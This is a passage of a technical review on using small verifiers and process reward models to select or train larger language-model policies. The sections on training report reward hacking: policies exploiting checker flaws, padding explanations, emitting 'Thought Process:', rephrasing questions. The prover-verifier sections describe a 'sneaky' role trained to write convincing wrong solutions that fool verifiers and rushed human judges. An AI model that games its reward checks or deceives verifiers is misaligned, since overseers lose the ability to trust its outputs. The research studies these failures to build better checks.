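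For the strongest families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the gain from verification was largest when the verifier came from a different family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Larger verifiers rejected fewer correct solutions, but they didn't consistently accept fewer wrong ones. Within a family, stronger models accepted more wrong solutions than weaker ones.

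A model may gain little from checking its own solution because it has already checked its work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were. The verifier accepted more of the policy's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A verifier may therefore accept an error because it would have reasoned the same way.

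The advantage of a different family is probably smaller than it looks. For a strong verifier, most models in other families are weaker, so they have more errors to remove and their errors are easier to catch. Strong models may also write similar solutions simply because they solve most problems. The averages combine stronger and weaker policies, so they don't show how much a small verifier helps a larger policy. Still, the results on similarity are a reason to choose a small verifier from a different family than the policy's.

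Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about science or general knowledge. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku without having solved it, but it usually has to know the relevant fact to check a factual answer.

### Step-by-step search or best-of-N

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, paired policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% with 512 candidates per problem, while Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with one. But the smallest PRM has 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger verifier always scored the 1B policy's candidates.

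The researchers compared best-of-N with two kinds of search. In beam search, the policy writes several versions of the next step, the PRM keeps the best ones, and the policy continues each in several ways. With 16 candidates, for example, the PRM might keep four, and the policy would continue each in four ways to produce 16 new candidates. The other method divides the candidates into groups and runs a beam search in each, so that the surviving solutions don't become too similar.

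Search worked better for small policies and best-of-N for large ones. For policies under 7B, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. For the 72B policies, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level.

Liu and colleagues explain that small policies need a verifier to keep each intermediate step correct, while large ones can reason well enough without one. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a small policy gets each step right 80% of the time. About 1% of its solutions are correct, and a set of 16 contains at least one correct solution 17% of the time. If a perfect verifier instead chooses among four versions of each step, the policy reaches a correct solution 97% of the time. A large policy that gets 99% of steps right writes a correct solution 82% of the time without a verifier, so the verifier rarely needs to intervene before the end.

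Search also gives the verifier more opportunities to mislead the policy. Best-of-N usually beat search when the PRM adapted poorly to the policy. In one case, an 8B policy had to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. One 8B PRM guided it to 660 and gave the last step a score of 0.81, although 660 contains 6s. With another 8B PRM, the policy reached the correct answer, 2,220.

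Better PRMs led to better results. For problems from MATH, Liu and colleagues fitted the curve

Y = 7.66 log X + 44.31,

where X is the PRM's score for judging steps and Y is the accuracy of the final answers. With natural logarithms, doubling the PRM's score would add about five points to the accuracy. The formula includes neither the PRM's size nor the policy's, so it can't show how small a verifier can be for a given policy.

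Two PRM sizes can be compared directly for one policy, Qwen2.5-7B. It got 76.8% of MATH-500 right on its own, 88.0% with a 7B PRM and 91.0% with a 72B PRM, so the smaller PRM gave about four fifths of the larger one's gain. On a 30-problem olympiad qualifying exam from 2024, the policy solved just one more problem with the 72B PRM than with the 7B PRM.

### When the PRM is smaller than the policy

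Liu and colleagues conclude that a 7B PRM can achieve strong results with a 72B policy. But choosing the most common answer, which needs no verifier, also works well for large policies. The table gives their MATH-500 results for each Qwen2.5 policy, with the best PRM strategy in the third numeric column.

| Policy | One solution | Majority vote | With a PRM | Gain over majority vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
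| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 29.2 |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 17.2 |
| 3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 10.6 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 7.4 |
| 14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 5.4 |
| 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 3.6 |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 4.6 |

For the smallest policy, the PRM removed about 55% of the errors left by majority voting, but for the two largest it removed only about a third. Having fewer errors to remove therefore doesn't fully explain the larger policies' smaller gains. The 7B policy's score matches the result with the 72B PRM, and the other rows may use that PRM too. If so, a 7B PRM would probably add less than 4.6 points to the 72B policy's majority vote.

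*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two clear cases of a PRM smaller than the policy. Skywork-PRM-1.5B chose among 32 solutions by each of two 7B policies. The table compares it with larger PRMs that chose among the same solutions.

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.8% | 51.3% |
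| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 72.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.4% | 53.7% |
| 7B Qwen PRM trained on human labels | 65.3% | 49.5% |
| 8B Llama PRM trained on Mistral's solutions | 68.7% | 54.2% |
| 8B Llama PRM trained on DeepSeek's solutions | 68.8% | 51.3% |

The 1.5B PRM did better than every larger PRM at choosing among Qwen2.5-7B's answers and tied for the best result on Mistral-7B's. Its training data included solutions by Qwen models, which may explain why it helped Qwen2.5-7B more. The test problems come from MATH's training set, so some of the PRMs may have been trained on them. Even so, the 1.5B PRM clearly helped policies almost five times its size, while a 7B PRM did worse than majority voting with both policies.

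### Combining the verifier with a vote

The policy's most common answer and the verifier's scores are both evidence, so using only one of them wastes information. Kuang and colleagues derive the best way to combine them under simplifying assumptions. Each solution votes for its own answer with weight

w = ln[P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + ln[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)],

where s is the PRM's score, q is the policy's chance of solving the problem and m is the number of different answers among the candidates. The first logarithm depends on how much more common the score is among correct solutions than among wrong ones. The second is larger for a more reliable policy.

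For example, suppose there are five different answers and the PRM gives a solution a low score that is eight times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the weight is −2.1 + 1.4 = −0.7, so the solution counts against its answer. If the policy solves it 90% of the time, the weight is −2.1 + 3.6 = 1.5, so the solution still counts in its answer's favour. The better the policy, the stronger the verifier's evidence has to be to change the result.

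The derivation assumes that the policy's solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. Real policies often make the same mistake repeatedly, so the formula gives too much weight to their most common answer.

Kuang and colleagues estimated simpler versions of these weights from a set of problems with known answers. On average across 35 pairs of policies and PRMs, the best version needed 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500 to match a vote weighted by the PRM's raw scores. This version made less difference for the 1.5B PRM. Compared with choosing the highest-scoring solution, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 54.2% to 55.6% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 72.5% to 72.0%. Weaver also weights evidence by its estimated reliability, but it combines many verifiers instead of combining one verifier with the policy's own answers.

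### When a 7B verifier is as useful as GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues also compared the verifier gains of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on whole solutions from the same policies. If a verifier rejected all of a policy's solutions to a problem, they used the policy's original accuracy.

The two verifiers were about equally useful with strong policies, on the easiest problems and on the hardest problems. In each case, each verifier raised accuracy by about ten points at most. With strong policies, both missed most of the errors. On the easiest problems, both accepted nearly all the correct solutions, and there were few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, neither could judge solutions reliably.

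Zhou and colleagues suggest testing a smaller and a larger verifier on a sample of problems with known answers, and using the smaller one if their balanced accuracies are close. In their test, this meant using Qwen2.5-7B for the hardest problems, where it reduced accuracy only slightly, and GPT-4o for problems that were hard but not among the hardest, where it gave much better results. However, similar balanced accuracies don't guarantee that either verifier is worth running.

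They also tested whether a strong verifier can make up for a weak policy. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. With GPT-4o as the verifier for both, the difference fell to 2.5 points. Medium and weaker policies gained the most because GPT-4o caught many of their errors, while they still wrote enough correct solutions for it to accept.

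On the same problems, adding GPT-4o as a verifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 93.8% to 95.4%. GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time, but it wrote 482 tokens per problem as the policy, compared with 193 as the verifier. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o as the policy with Qwen3-4B as the verifier.

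## Can a small verifier train a larger policy?

Training a policy with a verifier changes what the policy writes, unlike using the verifier only to choose among the policy's solutions. During training, the policy writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and each update makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The policy therefore also learns to make more of the mistakes that the verifier misses.

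### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

A verifier can catch nearly all of a policy's errors before training and miss all of them afterward. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions. Twenty are correct, and the verifier accepts 19 of them. Two contain the same faulty argument, which the verifier always accepts. The other 78 contain different mistakes, which it always rejects. The verifier therefore accepts 95% of the correct solutions and catches 97.5% of the incorrect ones. But the faulty argument earns the reward every time, while a correct solution earns it only 95% of the time. The policy would get the most reward by using the faulty argument in every solution, and the verifier's catch rate would then be zero. Selecting from too many candidates can similarly favor solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts, but training also makes the policy write them more often.

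Random errors do less harm. Many training methods have the policy write a group of solutions to the same problem and compare each reward with the group's average. If the verifier has acceptance rate A and catch rate C, correct solutions earn A on average and wrong ones earn 1 − C. The difference is

J = A + C − 1,

which is also the measure of reliability that Weaver estimates. As long as the verifier does better than guessing, J is above zero and the policy still learns, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Not every policy is so robust, and Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed.

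The same review covers an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who built specific flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger word before training and how much extra reward the word brought. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) attributes such damage to the pattern of the checker's errors, not their overall rate.

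Policies also find flaws that nobody planted. In one case from *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the language model serving as judge accepted. In another, a policy trained against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

A verifier's accuracy on fixed data is only a rough guide to how well it will train a policy. In one set of experiments, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, a much more accurate answer checker raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

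### Judges and policies of different sizes

The scaling study by Raychev and colleagues concerns preferences in creative writing, not reasoning steps. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and the judges 0.6 to 14 billion, and all were Qwen3 models. A policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge picked the better one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

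Stories have no correct answers to check against, so the researchers trained a 32B reference judge on Reddit users' votes and treated its preferences as ground truth. It agreed with the votes on 79% of story pairs it had not seen. The researchers trained the smaller judges on its preferences and also used it to rate the stories that the trained policies wrote. The ratings use chess's Elo system, in which a 100-point lead usually means winning about 64% of comparisons.

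The table gives ratings for policies whose judge gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Each rating is the average of the policy's five best during training.

| Judge | Policy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 |
| 8B | 4B | 1513 |
| 14B | 4B | 1630 |
| 4B | 8B | 1645 |

An 8B policy trained with a 4B judge got the highest rating, so a judge can train a policy twice its size. But the rating may be mostly due to the policy's own size, and the researchers didn't try that policy with a larger judge. For the 4B policy, larger judges kept helping even at two or three times the policy's size. In a formula fitted to 16 training runs, doubling the policy's size added 176 points and doubling the judge's size added 136.

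More accurate judges often trained worse policies. At every size, judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that only answered. Yet the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the average difference across all eight was 126 points. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

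Larger policies also seemed to stop improving sooner when trained with a reasoning judge. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best after about 460 training steps, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm this.

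The advantage of the answer-only judges is uncertain because the reference judge was also an answer-only model and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge 42 times, which is no better than chance. Repetitive writing could also receive high ratings. In one setting, the top-rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

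### The cost of a flawed verifier

Measuring the harm from a flawed verifier requires knowing the true reward for everything the policy writes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute that reward. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the decision.

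For example, suppose the system blocks every request that sends private data to an outside address. An explanation that cites the private data and the outside address is complete, and the user's role is irrelevant. The exact reward is high only if the explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest. The reward therefore depends on the reasons as well as the conclusion, as a step verifier's score should, although these explanations are much simpler than a mathematical proof.

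The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or a flawed version of it. They also scored every output with the exact reward, and this true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two separate runs.

| Reward used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
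| Checks only whether the necessary features are present | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two rewards that don't penalize irrelevant features. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the flawed reward rose to 0.940 on new requests while the true score fell to 0.667, so anyone watching only the training reward would have thought the run had succeeded.

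Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. Almost all of the explanations gave the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps, every explanation in a group earned the same reward and the model had no differences to learn from. The outdated rules did little damage because they still ranked most explanations correctly, even though their scores were often far too low.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, which they call its selection error, s. They also counted the share of training steps that contained anything to learn from, u. The loss in true score was roughly

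loss = β × s × u,

where β is 1.81 for verifiers that give scores that are too high on average and 0.77 for those whose scores are too low. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.6, an over-generous verifier costs 0.22 and an over-strict one 0.09.

These coefficients changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten further runs, clearly in seven, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. Generous verifiers again did more damage than strict ones, but the ratio of the damage could be anywhere between 1.0 and 10.5.

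One of the repeated runs suggests that a better policy is more likely to exploit a flaw. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the sufficiency check did almost no harm at first. After more preparatory training raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the same flawed reward lowered its score by 0.09. But most of the flawed verifiers were programs with a deliberate defect, so the experiment measures the effect of particular errors, not of verifier size.

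### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance is usually worse than a false rejection because it rewards a mistake, which the policy may then repeat. A false rejection withholds the reward from a correct solution, but the policy can still learn from other correct solutions that pass. The policy may also learn to avoid false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

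When the verifier's errors are random, false rejections and false acceptances do similar damage. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Which type does more damage may depend on the task. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false rejections more damaging on grade-school mathematics. The severe failures, such as the policy that only wrote "Thought Process:", come from false acceptances that a policy can trigger reliably.

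False rejections do the most harm on hard problems. If only one of 16 solutions is correct and the verifier rejects it, the whole group scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A small model can be well suited to reducing these errors. In one study, a 1.5B verifier rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised the trained policy's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The verifier could compare those answers with a reference answer, which is much easier than checking steps.

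This asymmetry is a problem for small step verifiers, since the weak verifiers tested on Hard2Verify erred mostly by accepting wrong steps. Plesner and colleagues compared two sizes of verifier in a programming task, also covered in *Checking the Checkers*. When a 4B verifier supplied the reward, the policy's true performance stalled while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. The best score with the 4B verifier was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30B verifier.

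### Step rewards from a second policy

A small model can help to train a larger one without judging whether steps are correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step according to how much it improves the chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate this, they have a second policy finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If Q is the second policy's success rate, then

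step reward = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step).

The second policy has to differ from the policy being trained. Standard methods already use the trained policy's own success rates to assign credit to steps, so adding those rates as a separate reward would change nothing.

The reward is uninformative if the second policy is too weak or too strong. A very weak policy fails from almost any point in a solution, so Q is close to 0 both before and after a good step. A very strong policy succeeds from almost any point, even after a useless or mistaken step, so Q stays close to 1. In both cases, the change in Q is about zero.

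One can see the effect by giving a policy more attempts, which makes it stronger. Suppose a step raises a policy's chance of success in a single attempt from 20% to 40%. The second policy is the same model with K attempts, and it succeeds if at least one attempt does. Its success rate is 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the chance of success in a single attempt.

| Attempts (K) | Success rate before the step | Success rate after the step | Step reward |
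|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.200 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 87.0% | 0.280 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.001 |

The good step stands out more with four attempts than with one, but with 32 attempts the reward almost disappears. Four attempts also worked best when Setlur and colleagues used such policies to guide a 2B model's search for solutions.

Using the success rate as the reward, instead of the change in it, can also reward steps that make no progress. A strong second policy can solve a problem after a step that only restates the question, so the step earns a high reward. In one experiment, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

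Setlur and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a useful second policy needs two properties. Its success rate must vary between the steps the first policy might take, and the steps that are good for one policy must not differ too much from those that are good for the other. Neither property requires the second policy to be stronger than the first.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The second policy was a copy of either the 2B or the 9B model from before this training. The 2B copy worked better for training both models, even though both soon became stronger than it. Adding step rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding only the final answer, and matched the accuracy of that simpler reward with about a sixth of the training.

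The 2B model tried to finish partial solutions to problems with known answers, and a separate verifier learned to predict how often it would succeed. The 2B model did not check the 9B model's reasoning, so a false step could earn a reward, as it can with other labels made from continuations.

### Step verifiers smaller than the policy

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of a step verifier training a larger policy. Its verifier has 4 billion parameters, and its two policies have 7 billion and 32 billion. A separate program compares the final answers with known ones, so the verifier only has to find solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

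Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions from three models and found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. When they trained a 7B policy with the usual reward for correct answers alone, the share of these flawed solutions stayed at about 30% even as the policy solved more problems.

To train the verifier, the researchers collected 85,000 solutions with correct answers and had Qwen3-32B mark the first wrong step. The verifier earned a reward for correctly judging whether a solution was faulty, and the reward was smaller the further its chosen step was from the marked one. After training, it scored higher on ProcessBench than Qwen3-32B.

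The policy then received one of three rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer with no faulty step
- 0 for a correct answer with a faulty step
- −1 for a wrong answer

The effect of giving faulty solutions a reward of 0 depends on the other rewards in the group. Early in training, wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, so the average reward is below zero and the policy learns to write more faulty solutions. Once sound solutions are in the majority, the average is above zero and the policy learns to avoid faulty ones. Ding and colleagues designed the reward this way because faulty solutions seem to help a policy at first and hold it back later.

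This design also limits the damage a weak verifier can do, because the verifier affects only which correct answers count for more. A wrong answer gets −1 whatever the verifier outputs. If the verifier accepted every solution, the rewards would be 1 and −1, as in ordinary training. If it flagged errors in every solution, they would be 0 and −1, which has the same effect because the training method rescales rewards within each group.

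Both policies did better on two sets of olympiad qualifying problems and on graduate-level science questions than they did with ordinary training, and they wrote fewer faulty solutions. Training took less than 20% longer. The policy improved less when the same 4B model did the checking without its special training.

A more detailed reward from the verifier worked worse. Ding and colleagues rewarded the policy for the share of steps before the first error. The policy learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, which left gaps in its reasoning. Its performance improved at first, then leveled off.

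Other work suggests using a large verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a 32B verifier to train a 1.7B policy on problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The verifier judges whole answers. According to the paper, the best results required a verifier that was much stronger than the policy and had been trained on the policy's own solutions.

A verifier trained only once can still become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the verifier's training data, a form of distribution shift. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) updates the PRM and the policy in turn. The PRM learns to score expert solutions above the policy's latest attempts, and the policy then learns from the PRM's scores. Policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters trained this way did better on mathematics and programming than those trained with several earlier kinds of PRM.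 But the method needs expert solutions, and a developer training the most capable model may have none that are better than the model's own.

### Training a policy to be checkable

One can train the policy to write solutions that a weak verifier can check, instead of making the verifier stronger. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check.

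The first policy was trained only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then set up a game between the policy (the "prover") and a much smaller verifier. The policy tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution the policy writes in the helpful role and reject every wrong solution that any policy of the same kind could produce.

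Each round of the game has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original policy and from earlier rounds. Known answers determine which are correct, so nobody has to label individual steps.
2. The policy learns to play both roles against that verifier.

The next round starts again from the original models, but the verifier's training data now includes the latest attempts to fool it.

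The policy's reward depends on how convincing the verifier scores a solution as being, compared with others in its group. A solution that scores two points above the average earns 2 if it suits its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −2 if it doesn't. Every solution below the average earns −1. A wrong solution in the helpful role that scores half a point above the average therefore loses only 0.5, while a correct one below the average loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put suiting the role ahead of being convincing, but the game worked less well. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

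### Size gaps and human judges

Kirchner and colleagues measured model size by pretraining compute. They tested verifiers with as little as one ten-thousandth of the policy's compute and as much as the same amount. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the policy's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the policy wrote poor solutions. When the two models had equal compute, the policy's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

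A very small verifier may be too weak to check solutions. If the verifier is as large as the policy, the policy may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when playing the sneaky role. But the researchers tuned the training settings for a verifier with a thousandth of the policy's computation, so verifiers of other sizes may have failed partly because the settings didn't suit them.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate attackers to write convincing wrong solutions. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the policy's computation. Some attackers succeeded until the fifth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the policy's computation.

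Another experiment rewarded the policy for the verifier's score alone, without roles or known answers. The policy learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed this failure, but there was no clear sign that the policy's solutions became easier for people to judge.

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave almost 16,000 verdicts. As the game went on, they judged the helpful role's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the policy was much more accurate than the original, and its solutions were about as easy to judge.

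In an earlier test with ten people, sneaky solutions also became harder to spot from round to round. This suggests that solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool people in a hurry. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The helpful policy remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. That is a large gap for easy problems with standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues note that the tax might be smaller if one model found the answer and another wrote the explanation.

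### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, whether or not it is correct. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

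The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This follows from the design, because a translator that copies the answer is as accurate as the solver even if its explanations are useless. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on people. The sneaky role needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

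The ordinary game may also have done badly because its policy had to write the checkable solution directly, while the new system could first work through the problem in the solver's own way. Kim and Lee suggest letting the ordinary policy reason privately before it writes its solution, which would show how much of the tax comes from combining the two goals.

Another weakness is that the reward encourages the translator to make wrong answers look more convincing than average. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and ideally the translator would make those mistakes easy to see. During training, however, a faithful translation of a wrong answer loses two points if the verifier finds it less convincing than the average of its group. If the verifier finds it more convincing, it loses one point for each standard deviation above the average. In a group of four, no translation can be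 more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so an above-average translation always loses less than a below-average one.
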